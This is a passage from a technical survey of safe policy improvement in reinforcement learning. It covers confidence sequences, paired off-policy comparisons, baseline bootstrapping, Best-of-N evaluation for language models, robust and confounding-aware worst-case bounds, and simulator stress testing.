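The team can then check the bound after every trajectory and deploy the candidate as soon as the bound reaches the baseline. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this gated deployment, a term they take from earlier work. The method also works when the logging policy changes as it learns, and the team doesn't need to know the largest possible weight. It still requires overlap, which rules out logs from an algorithm whose choices are fully determined by the past.

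The margin must be wider to cover every possible stopping point, but in large samples it shrinks only slightly more slowly than an ordinary one, at a rate of √(log log t / t) instead of √(1/t). If we treat each pair of actions in the two-decision example as a single choice, the simplest version of the bound clears the baseline after somewhat more than 40,000 trajectories. The empirical Bernstein bound, which also holds at any sample size but allows only one look at the data, took 20,400. Being able to look at any time therefore roughly doubles the data needed in this example. The theory covers problems with a single decision, and long trajectories would bring back the enormous weights described in earlier sections.

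Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, extends this to many candidates. With m policies, each gets a confidence sequence with an error rate of α/m. A policy drops out when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − α, the procedure never eliminates the best policy, however often the analyst looks. The data needed to single out the best policy grow with

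$$\frac{\ln m+\ln\ln(1/\Delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the runner-up. Going from 20 candidates to 2,000 adds only 4.6 to the numerator, while halving the gap quadruples the whole expression. A team that only wants to replace its current policy doesn't have to wait for a single winner. It can include the current policy among the m and switch as soon as any candidate's lower bound exceeds the current policy's upper bound.

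### Fresh test data in every round

Radi, Hanna and colleagues proposed a routine for a learner that keeps improving while another policy supplies the data in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2021). Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor developed it further in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (2024). In each round, the learner requests new trajectories, adds some to its training data and uses the others to compute a bootstrap lower bound on its policy's value. It deploys the policy if the bound exceeds the estimated value of the policy that produced the data. Otherwise it requests more trajectories. Because the test trajectories are new each round, no policy is tested on data it was trained on.

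Fresh data make each round's test valid, but the chance of deploying a policy that is no better than the baseline still grows with the number of rounds. If none of the candidates in ten rounds is better than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability of deploying at least one of them is about 40%. Testing each round at 0.5% would keep the total below 5%. Because the bootstrap is approximate, the actual error rates may differ from these.

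On mountain car, each round supplied 20 trajectories for training and 280 for testing, and the results are averages over 40 runs. With Double DQN, a standard learning algorithm, the model-based and doubly robust bounds showed by the fourth round that the new policy was better. The bound from self-normalised importance sampling did not show this in any of the ten rounds, although the policy was in fact better. The same happened on a pendulum swing-up task. Importance sampling was most accurate for policies that imitated the logged behaviour, and those policies had little or no improvement to detect.

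Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the routine to hospital records of sepsis. They had too few records to use fresh test data in each round, so they used the same test set in all 20 rounds, which they acknowledge creates a multiple-testing problem. Of the three estimators' lower bounds, the doubly robust one eventually rose above the clinicians' estimated value, but those from importance sampling and the model did not. A team that checked all three and deployed because of the most favourable one would have made a further selection, and nobody knows the policy's true value.

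### Comparing two policies on the same log

When the team has to estimate the baseline too, it can bound the difference between the two policies on one log. If the current policy produced the log, its estimate is the plain average return. The estimated improvement is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i-1)\,G_i,$$

and the team accepts the candidate if a lower bound on this difference is at least zero. *Δ-OPE* (2024) develops this approach for problems with a single decision. The variance of a difference is

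$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

so estimating the difference is easier than estimating the candidate's value alone whenever twice the covariance exceeds the variance of the current policy's estimate. The two estimates share the luck of the same log, and subtracting removes some of it.

The benefit depends on how similar the candidate is to the current policy, which picks "new" 20% of the time. The table compares the usual candidate, which picks it 80% of the time, with a modest one that picks it 30% of the time. The modest candidate has a value of 0.73, an improvement of only 0.01 over the current policy.

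| Method | Trajectories, 80% candidate | Trajectories, 30% candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the difference on one log | 5,700 | 2,650 |
| Treat the baseline as exactly 0.72 | 5,900 | 8,300 |
| Bound the difference, using a separate log of this size for each policy | 6,000 | 13,700 |
| Require the candidate's lower bound to exceed the current policy's upper bound | 7,900 | 27,100 |

As before, the figures are based on a normal approximation and the assumption that the estimates equal the true values. For the 80% candidate, nearly all the noise comes from the weights of 16, so pairing hardly helps. For the 30% candidate, pairing cuts the data needed by a factor of ten compared with separate bounds. It also requires less data than knowing the baseline exactly would, because it cancels random variation in the outcomes that affects both policies.

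A control variate also helps here: subtracting the best β from each return in the formula lowers the requirements to about 1,170 and 630 trajectories. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) applies such an estimator to live experiments that compare two policies, and reports that it is guaranteed to reduce variance when the policies have common support. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) also designs the logging policy for the comparison. An action that both policies choose with the same probability gets zero weight in the difference, so the experiment needs data only on actions whose probabilities differ.

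When the policies make several decisions, less cancels out. Once they have taken different actions, they may reach different states, and their later choices matter even where they agree. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles this by estimating how much more or less often each policy visits each state than a reference policy does.

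Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use the most demanding rule in the table. Their algorithm learns to rank search results or classify texts. After every interaction, it checks whether the learned policy's lower bound reaches the deployed policy's upper bound, and deploys the learned policy if so. They prove that at any given time the algorithm avoids a worse deployment with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% in their experiments. This guarantee doesn't cover all the checks together. The algorithm also computes its bounds on records that trained the policy, although the proof treats the policy as fixed.

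They observed no bad deployments, but caution helped in some cases and not in others. When simulated users clicked almost at random, the algorithm never deployed a new ranker on two of the three ranking datasets, although a method that learned by experimenting on users improved on both. On another dataset with the same kind of clicks, the experimenting method fell below the baseline, so caution was the better choice. A version that compared only the point estimates deployed sooner and caused no harm in any experiment. All the learned policies started from the current one and made single decisions, which makes a point estimate much more reliable than it would be over a long horizon.

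### Copying the current policy where data are scarce

A candidate often fails because it relies on actions that the log rarely contains. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method, SPIBB, that limits this reliance during learning. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the current policy's probability for that action, while the remaining probabilities can be optimised.

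Suppose that in some state the current policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their estimated values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, but C has appeared only four times in the data. An ordinary learner would always choose C. SPIBB leaves C at 0.2 because it has so little data, and moves the remaining 0.8 to B. A variant can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it, so it would drop C entirely if C looked worse than B. This variant has no safety proof, but Laroche and colleagues found it even safer in their experiments, and usually better on average.

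For the main version, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy is worse than the current one by no more than

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\text{estimated improvement},$$

where V_max is the largest possible size of the return, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The slack grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a measure of the horizon, while the data that trajectory weights require can grow exponentially.

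The constants are very large. In a gridworld with 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, returns between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.05, getting the first term down to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million records for each state and action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments. That makes the first term about 181, even though no policy can be worse than another by more than 2. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data needed for such guarantees as substantial, and SPIBB as a practical alternative. At practical thresholds, the evidence for SPIBB's safety therefore comes from experiments.

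In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets per setting, trained a policy on each, and measured both the overall mean performance and the average of the worst 1%. SPIBB did better than its competitors on both measures, in a gridworld and in randomly generated environments. The competitors included the 2015 method with a held-out safety test, which did best here with a permitted error rate of 90%. With so little data, that method could improve on the current policy only when its test was too lenient to offer much protection.

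A held-out safety test is still useful with SPIBB, because SPIBB alone doesn't measure the new policy on fresh data. If the new policy copies the current one in most situations, its weights are close to 1 and the paired comparison needs relatively little data.

### How many answers a language model should sample

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing it. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and a separate scoring model picks the one it rates highest. A larger N raises the score, but the scoring model is imperfect, so the real quality of the answers can peak and then fall. The developer has to choose N, where N = 1 means using the model without best-of-N sampling.

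In October 2026, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, treated this as off-policy evaluation. The log contains one ordinary response per prompt and its true reward. Importance weights normally require the probability of each response, which many commercial models don't reveal. For Best-of-N, a response's rank is enough. If a share F of the model's responses to a prompt would score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is

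$$w_N=N F^{\,N-1}.$$

With N = 4, a response better than 90% of the others has a weight of 2.9, and a median one has a weight of 0.5. The evaluator estimates F by drawing more responses and counting how many score lower. The evaluator can also combine the weighted estimate with a predicted reward to make it doubly robust.

To choose N, Schweisthal and colleagues compute a paired difference between each N and N = 1 for every prompt. They then compute simultaneous lower bounds on the improvements, using a bootstrap that accounts for the overlap between the estimates. They pick the N with the highest lower bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise keep N = 1. As the log grows, the probability of choosing an N that is worse than the unmodified model falls to at most α, the permitted error rate, but this limit is not guaranteed for a log of any given size.

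They tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 3,973 logged prompts and values of N up to 256. The table shows results for one language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with two scoring models. With the weaker scorer, every N above 1 reduced accuracy. With the better one, sampling more responses could raise accuracy by up to 3.11 percentage points.

| Rule for choosing N | Harmful choices, weaker scorer | Average gain, better scorer |
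|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted estimate | 77% | 2.57 points |
| Highest lower bound, weighted | 1% | 0.38 points |
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 73% | 2.91 points |
| Highest lower bound, doubly robust | 14% | 2.23 points |

With the weaker scorer, choosing by the estimate alone did harm in about three quarters of the repetitions. Using the lower bound instead prevented most of this harm. The weighting version of the bound was very safe but gave up most of the available gain, while the doubly robust version kept more of the gain but made more mistakes.

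The 14% share of harmful choices is well above the 5% that a valid 95% bound would allow. At N = 256, the doubly robust 95% intervals for this pair of models contained the true value only 85% of the time. The mean squared weight at that N is about 128, which implies an effective sample size of about 31 from nearly 4,000 prompts, and the researchers measured about 25. Allowing N up to 512 raised the share of harmful choices to 33%. Developers who use this rule would do better to exclude values of N that they can barely evaluate from the log.

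## Worst-case bounds when the environment may differ from the logs

The safety test protects against sampling error in the log but not against changes in the environment since logging, because its lower confidence bound applies to the candidate's value in the environment that produced the log. To allow for such changes, the evaluator estimates the candidate's worst-case value, which is its lowest value across a chosen set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set.

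More logged data tightens a confidence bound but doesn't raise the worst-case value, because the environment can change in ways that past data doesn't show.

An uncertainty set can also account for sampling error. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) estimates the next-state probabilities from the log and includes every environment within a certain distance of the estimates, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires about 5,000 records of each state-action pair to reduce that distance to 0.1. If the set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy's lowest value over the set is a valid lower confidence bound. An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that this guarantee also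 covers a policy chosen for its high worst-case value, because the bound holds for all policies at once whenever the set contains the true environment.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process has a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities instead of a single known version. The worst-case value of a policy π is

$$V^-(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_P(\pi),$$

where V_P(π) is the policy's value if the transition probabilities are P. Researchers often describe this as a game in which an adversary sees the policy and then picks the environment.

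Computing the policy's minimum value can be very hard. Grand-Clément proves this with an example where the policy earns a reward at only one location, so the worst environment is the one that returns it there as rarely as possible. The constraints link the locations by requiring the probabilities of entering each one to add up to 1. The value can then reach its lower bound only if some route through the network visits every location exactly once before coming back, and deciding whether such a route exists is a well-known hard problem.

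Rectangularity removes this difficulty. A set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state without regard to its choices in other states. It is (s, a)-rectangular if the choices are also separate for each action. The adversary can then minimise one state at a time, and the worst-case value satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

$$V^-(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^-(s')\big].$$

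Here 𝒫_s is the set of transition probabilities allowed in state s. The adversary's problem is in effect an ordinary Markov decision process in which the action in state s is a choice from 𝒫_s, so standard algorithms can solve it.

### How rectangular sets can be too pessimistic

Real changes often affect many states through one common cause. For example, a high electricity price hurts the owner of an empty battery and helps the owner of a full one. But a rectangular set can include an environment in which the price tends to be high when the battery is empty and low when it is full.

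In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown probability p affects two starting states, each of which occurs half the time. A policy earns 1 − p on average in the first state and p − 0.5 in the second. Its value is 0.25 whatever p is, because the two effects of p cancel. If the adversary may choose p separately for each state, it can use p = 1 in the first and p = 0 in the second, and the worst-case value falls to −0.25.

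Non-rectangular sets avoid such combinations and arise naturally in statistics. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists joint confidence regions and factor models among their sources. Evaluating a policy over such sets is NP-hard in general, by a 2013 theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues cited in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). However, *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that this hardness result does not apply to a useful class of sets that limit the size of the change with an Lp norm, and it develops algorithms for evaluating policies over them.

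### Changing each probability by a factor of Λ

Bennett and colleagues use an (s, a)-rectangular set that is easy to describe. If P is the logged environment, a new environment U belongs to the set when

$$\frac1\Lambda\le\frac{U(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,a)}\le\Lambda$$

for every state, action and next state. With Λ = 1, nothing can change. With Λ = 2, any next state can become up to twice as likely or half as likely. The evaluator can set a different Λ for each state and action.

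The adversary's best choice is simple. It ranks the possible next states by their worst-case value, multiplies the probability of the worst ones by Λ, and divides the rest by Λ. The probabilities still add up to 1 if the worst group has a total logged probability of 1/(1 + Λ). The worst-case Bellman equation therefore becomes a mixture of the ordinary mean and the CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes:

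$$Q^-(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\left[\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb E\big[V^-(s')\big]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(1+\Lambda)}\big[V^-(s')\big]\right].$$

Both the mean and the CVaR use the logged next-state probabilities, so the evaluator can estimate both from the log. For example, suppose three equally likely next states are worth 10, 6 and 2, and Λ = 2. The mean is 6 and the worst third averages 2, so the mixture is ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4. The adversary gets the same result by giving the worst state a probability of 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each.

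In the two-decision example, the actions determine the state, so only the final success or failure can shift. The adversary multiplies each failure rate by Λ. After zero, one and two "new" actions, the success rates become 1 − 0.30Λ, 1 − 0.25Λ and 1 − 0.20Λ. Weighting them by the candidate's frequencies gives

$$V^-(\text{candidate})=1-0.22\,\Lambda.$$

This holds up to Λ ≈ 2.3, where the limit on how far success rates may fall begins to matter. The candidate's worst-case value is 0.736 at Λ = 1.2 and falls to today's baseline of 0.72 at Λ ≈ 1.27.

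A finite log also adds sampling error. The table uses the better reweighting estimators from earlier and a normal approximation, with estimates that happen to equal the true values.

| Logged trajectories | 95% lower bound, logged environment | 95% lower bound, worst case at Λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.712 | 0.655 |
| 10,000 | 0.759 | 0.710 |
| 100,000 | 0.773 | 0.728 |
| Unlimited | 0.780 | 0.736 |

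Passing the test against 0.72 takes about 1,280 trajectories if the environment stays the same and about 25,900 if it may shift by Λ = 1.2. At Λ = 1.3, the candidate would fail even with unlimited data.

The shifts accumulate over longer horizons. If patients have a 1% chance of dying each day, 61% survive 50 days. Worst-case survival is 55% with Λ = 1.2 and 36% with Λ = 2.

### Estimating the worst case from records

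Estimating a worst-case value is harder than ordinary off-policy evaluation because the log must cover the states that the candidate policy would visit in the worst environment. Even if the candidate itself had produced the log, that environment would lead it to states that the log rarely contains.

Bennett and colleagues estimate three functions: the worst-case Q-function, the threshold that separates the worst next states from the rest, and the visitation ratio in the worst environment. They fit the first two with a version of fitted Q evaluation that alternates between estimating the threshold and updating the Q-function. They then combine all three in an estimator that resembles double reinforcement learning and has the same large-sample guarantees if the estimates of the three functions converge somewhat faster than n to the power −1/4. A normal approximation then gives a lower bound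 that allows for both the shift and the limited data. If the Q-function is right, errors in the other two can only make the estimate too low in large logs, so the bound stays valid.

They tested the estimator on an artificial control problem where they could calculate the true worst case. Each of ten repetitions used 20,000 records, half for fitting the functions and half for the final estimate. The table gives the typical error on a 0-to-1 value scale.

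| Λ | Q-function alone | Visitation ratio alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 0.079 | 0.229 | 0.076 |

The combined estimator was the most accurate at every Λ, but it beat the Q-function alone by a large margin only when the environment could not change. The researchers also ran the fitting procedure five times on each dataset and kept the 80th percentile of the estimates, because poor fits tend to give values that are too low. This is risky for a lower bound, because it would push the bound too high if poor fits instead gave values that were too high.

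A second test used a sepsis simulator built from hospital records. Bennett and colleagues chose a policy with little training as the candidate, to represent a risky new proposal. The reward was 1 for recovery, 0 for death and 0.5 while treatment continued. With no shift, the combined estimate was 0.532, which matches the true value. It fell to 0.515 at Λ = 2 and 0.338 at Λ = 4. The last figure implies about 32 more deaths than recoveries in every 100 steps, with later steps discounted.

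The true worst-case values in the sepsis test are unknown, but they cannot rise as Λ grows, because a larger Λ gives the adversary more options. The estimates from the visitation ratio alone rose from 0.386 at Λ = 1 to 0.534 at Λ = 2, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. The combined estimates fell as Λ grew, although at Λ = 4 they varied by about 0.09 in either direction between runs on the same data.

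### Above today's baseline, or better in every environment

A worst-case value above 0.72 means the candidate will do at least as well as the current policy does today. But a change in the environment would affect the current policy too. In the two-decision example, the current policy has a worst-case value of 1 − 0.28Λ, which is about 0.64 at Λ = 1.27. The candidate would still be worth 0.72 in that environment, so keeping the current policy would be a mistake.

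A candidate that passes the test against 0.72 may still be worse than the current policy in some environments. At Λ = 1.25, the candidate passes because its worst-case value is 0.725, but the uncertainty set also includes an environment with success rates of 0.76 after no "new" actions and 0.75 after one or two. In that environment, the candidate is worth 0.750 and the current policy 0.756, so switching would do slight harm.

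To find out whether the candidate is always better, the evaluator has to compare the two policies in the same environment and find the smallest difference:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big[V_P(\pi_c)-V_P(\pi_b)\big].$$

If this is positive, the candidate beats the current policy π_b in every environment in the set. Petrik and colleagues search for the policy that makes it as large as possible, which they call minimising the robust baseline regret. A stricter test requires the candidate's worst case to be at least as good as the current policy's best case, even though the two cases can come from different environments.

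| Test in the two-decision example | Largest Λ at which the candidate passes |
|---|---|
| Candidate's worst case is at least 0.72 | 1.27 |
| Candidate is at least as good in every environment | 1.22 |
| Candidate's worst case is at least the current policy's best case | 1.13 |

Rectangularity affects the middle row, where the adversary makes two "new" actions less successful and two "standard" actions more successful. A change that affects everyone, such as a nursing shortage, might instead multiply all the failure rates by the same factor k. The candidate's advantage is then 0.28k − 0.22k = 0.06k, which is positive for every k, so the candidate is better in every environment in this more realistic set, although its value drops below 0.72 when k exceeds 1.27.

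Petrik and colleagues give an example where the strict test rejects a candidate that is better than the current policy in both possible environments. Both policies pass through a very uncertain state, where they take the same action, and the candidate earns 1 more in a state that is well understood. Depending on the environment, the current policy earns 10 or −10 and the candidate earns 11 or −9. The strict test rejects the candidate because its worst result, −9, is below the current policy's best, 10, and it would reject the current policy compared with itself for the same reason.

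Sometimes only a randomised policy can guarantee an improvement. Suppose one change to the current policy gains 1 in the first of two possible environments and nothing in the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin flip gives an expected gain of 0.5 in either environment.

Finding the smallest difference is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, because the adversary needs one environment that is bad for the candidate and good for the current policy. The problem becomes easy if the effects of the current policy's actions are known exactly, since its value is then a fixed number. Petrik and colleagues assume this in their practical algorithm because the current policy usually produced the log. If the assumption is wrong, the true environment may lie outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds.

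The experiments covered a simulated website and a battery that buys and sells electricity. In the battery problem, the physics of charging is well understood, so only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain. With few records, the algorithm improved on the current policy by changing that policy's actions only where the model was reliable. Treating the estimated model as exact could give a policy much worse than the current one. The battery results are averages over only five runs.

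### Hidden causes of limited strength

The logs can also be misleading when the environment hasn't changed, if unrecorded causes influenced both the actions and the outcomes. In that case, the uncertainty set contains the environments that could have produced the same logs.

Bennett and colleagues' set can cover this case too, but only if the hidden cause is drawn afresh at every step. A lasting cause can distort the estimates exponentially, which is why Namkoong and colleagues assume that it influences only one decision, at a known time. They limit its strength with a number Γ:

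$$\frac{\pi_b(a\mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u')}\le\Gamma.$$

If two patients have the same recorded history h but different hidden causes u and u′, their odds of receiving action a instead of a′ differ by a factor of at most Γ.

To see how this gives a bound, suppose that doctors give antibiotics to half of a group of similar patients, and that 80% of the treated patients survive. The log doesn't show how the untreated patients would have done with antibiotics. Namkoong and colleagues use an earlier result that a limit on the odds of treatment also limits how different the two groups can be. The evaluator can reweight the treated patients to represent the untreated ones, and no weight may be more than Γ times another. The worst case gives each death Γ times the weight of each survival:

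$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\,\Gamma}.$$

At Γ = 2 this is 0.667. Always giving antibiotics would therefore save at least ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.667 = 73.3% of the patients.

A simpler bound divides the weight of every good outcome by Γ, which gives only 40%. It is valid but very loose, because it lets all the weights shrink together even though they should still average 1.

If 60% of the untreated patients survive, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 67.5% for never using antibiotics at Γ = 2. Antibiotics therefore remain the better choice at that level of confounding. The bounds for the two policies meet at Γ ≈ 2.67, which statisticians call the design sensitivity. The simpler bounds meet at only 1.15.

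When one of several decisions is confounded, the evaluator applies ordinary importance weights to the others. For the confounded decision, the evaluator finds the worst case by fitting a regression that penalises errors in one direction Γ times as heavily as errors in the other. Estimates from the log approach the worst-case bound as the log grows, if the regression has the right form and the log has overlap.

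Namkoong and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions. They compared two policies that differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the start, where giving them is better. With a true Γ of 5, the simulated doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of the patients with good prospects and 31% of the others. The method's bounds ranked the policies correctly up to Γ = 5.6, while the simpler bounds did so only up to 1.75. An evaluator who correctly believed that Γ was at most 5 could therefore have reached the right conclusion only with the method's bounds.

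A simulation of therapy for children with autism compared two policies. The first began with language therapy and added a speech device for slow responders, and the second used the device from the start. In a version where the first policy was truly worse, ordinary off-policy evaluation ranked it higher, but the method's bounds at Γ = 2, the true value, showed that hidden causes could explain its entire apparent advantage. In a version where the first policy was truly better, its advantage held for Γ up to 4.2.

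These simulations were built with only one confounded decision, so they satisfied the method's assumption. Namkoong and colleagues note that even two to five confounded decisions would need a different method, because the optimisation would no longer be convex.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the tightest possible bound in problems with a single decision and any number of treatments. Earlier methods for learning policies had to solve an unstable optimisation problem, and their bounds could be looser than necessary. The paper's estimator also has the lowest achievable variance in large samples.

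Hess and colleagues define Γ by comparing a patient's odds of treatment with the odds for everyone who has the same recorded history, while Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds of two patients with that history. If half of these patients receive a treatment, a Γ of 2 under the first definition allows individual probabilities from one third to two thirds. Under the second definition, Γ must be 4 to allow the same range, so values of Γ from different papers may not be comparable.

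Hidden causes also matter when an evaluator asks what would have happened to one particular patient. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, and a patient died after taking the first. The second might cure exactly the patients whom the first does not, or exactly the same ones, so this patient's chance of survival with the second drug could be anything from 0 to 1. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) bound such probabilities while allowing for sampling error in the transition probabilities. To avoid bounds as wide as 0 to 1, they add two assumptions about how outcomes under different actions are related. An evaluator can't confirm these assumptions from the log, because it records only what happened under the action taken.

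### When the old policy was a fixed rule

When a fixed rule chose the logged actions, the evaluator knows the candidate policy's outcomes only where it agrees with that rule. Where they disagree, the logs contain no outcomes for the candidate's action, so the evaluator needs a worst-case bound for those outcomes.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* obtains a worst-case bound by limiting how quickly expected outcomes can change between similar cases. Suppose a rule treats everyone with a score of 10 or more, and 60% of the people who score exactly 10 do well. If the success rate with treatment can change by at most one percentage point per point of score, then at least 57% of people who score 7 would do well with treatment. If 55% of them do well without it, the new policy can safely treat them. At a score of 4, the guarantee is only 54%, so if 55% do well untreated, the new policy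 follows the old rule and leaves them untreated.

The old rule's value can be estimated directly from the log, so the policy with the best worst-case value also has the best worst-case improvement. Petrik and colleagues identified this easy case. In a numerical illustration, the safe policy improved outcomes by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible policy. That calculation used the correct limit on how quickly outcomes change, but a real evaluator would have to assume a limit.

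The same approach applies to the house rule that forbids a second "new" action. If q is the unknown success rate after two "new" actions, the candidate's value is 0.268 + 0.64q. The value of the policy with the house rule is 0.718, so the candidate is better if q is at least 0.703. The success rate after one "new" action is 0.75, so a team could justify switching to the candidate if it was sure that a second one would lower the rate by no more than 4.7 percentage points.

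The paper's main application was a pretrial risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 cases. The assessment flags people at higher risk of a new violent offence by adding up points for factors such as age and past convictions. The new method could safely flag fewer people if the analysts counted a violent offence as a small enough harm. When they counted it as a large harm, the method kept the existing rule. It also kept the existing rule for recommending cash bail, because the data were too noisy to support a change.

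### Choosing Λ and Γ

The result depends on Λ and Γ, but the logs can't determine their values. In the two-decision example, a team could choose Λ = 1.2 if it wants to deploy the candidate, or 1.3 if it doesn't. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. Hess and colleagues also mention heuristics based on the data.

The objection is much weaker when the evaluator reports the value of Λ at which the conclusion changes. A threshold of Λ ≈ 1.27 means that the candidate stays above today's baseline unless its failure rate rises by a factor of more than 1.27, from 22% to about 28%. People who know the hospital can judge whether such an increase is likely, though they may disagree.

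Past variation gives a rough benchmark for Λ. If the failure rate after two "new" actions is 20% overall but has been as high as 25% in some years, a Λ below 1.25 would exclude changes that have already happened. For Γ, the evaluator can leave out a recorded cause, such as blood pressure, and measure how much it affects the odds of treatment. If blood pressure changes the odds by a factor of 3, a result that fails at Γ = 1.5 depends on hidden causes being much weaker than blood pressure. Neither benchmark is an upper limit, since the next change or a hidden cause could be stronger than anything on record.

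The same Λ can also allow very different changes. With Λ = 2, a failure rate of 1% can rise to 2%, while a rate of 50% can rise to 75%. Using a single value for every state and action is a strong assumption, and a small Λ where the process is well understood and a larger one elsewhere may be better. The team should fix these values, like the choice of metric, before it sees the results.

In the earlier example where the success rate after two "new" actions fell from 0.80 to 0.65, the failure rate rose from 20% to 35%. Λ must be at least 1.75 to cover that change, and at 1.75 the candidate's worst-case value is 0.615. A team that required a worst-case value above 0.72 would reject the candidate, but it would also reject the current policy, whose worst case is 0.51. Large uncertainty sets often lead to rejecting both policies, so comparing the candidate with the current policy in the same environment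 becomes more useful as the set grows.

No finite Λ covers an outcome that was impossible in the logged environment, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. If a new type of pump can fail in a way that the old one could not, the worst-case value will not include that failure. The team would have to add the failure to the model or look for it another way, such as by searching a simulator.

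## Simulated worst cases

A simulator can include events that no log contains, such as the failure of a new type of pump, as long as someone has programmed them in. Developers can also use it to test conditions that would be too dangerous to try in reality.

Developers use simulators for three purposes. Scenario testing runs the policy on a fixed list of hard situations. Falsification searches for a situation in which the policy fails. Rare-event estimation estimates how often the policy would fail in normal use. People easily confuse the three because they all produce simulated failures, but only rare-event estimation gives a probability of failure.

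### Running a fixed list of hard scenarios

A hospital might test a dosing policy on 50 simulated patients, some with failing kidneys and others with late or missing blood results. It can rerun the same cases on every new version of the policy, which helps it notice when an update has made something worse. But a policy that fails 5 of the 50 cases wouldn't necessarily fail 10% of real patients. Adding 50 easy cases would halve the failure rate without changing the policy.

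*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a large list of this kind, with 273 settings that disturb things such as friction, sensor readings or the delay before an action takes effect. The researchers trained each policy, froze it and ran it under the disturbances. Their main comparison covered 220 settings, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. At the mildest of four levels of disturbance, algorithms designed for robustness scored 10.3 points more than standard ones, on a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task. At the most severe level, the lead fell to 5.1 points, and both groups did much worse.

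It was hard to guess which disturbances would matter. A robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% when the camera images were blurred. Algorithms didn't reliably do best against the type of disturbance they were meant to resist. Combined disturbances were worse than any single one, and in two tasks they pushed the strongest algorithms below half of their normal scores. Testing one disturbance at a time can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

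The result also depends on what the test measures. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two policies scored 99.6% for performance, but one stayed within its safety budget for joint limits in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

### Training an adversary to cause failures

A list covers only the cases that people thought of. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second policy, called the adversary, to make the system fail. The adversary controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. In an early application, Lee and colleagues searched for the most likely ways that a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system could let two planes collide.

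Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the adversary's usual reward as

$$
\text{reward}=\begin{cases}R_F & \text{if the run ends in failure,}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure,}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}
$$

R_F is zero or positive, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. In the last line, p is the probability of the disturbance x_t in state s_t under normal conditions, so the adversary receives a larger penalty for less likely disturbances.

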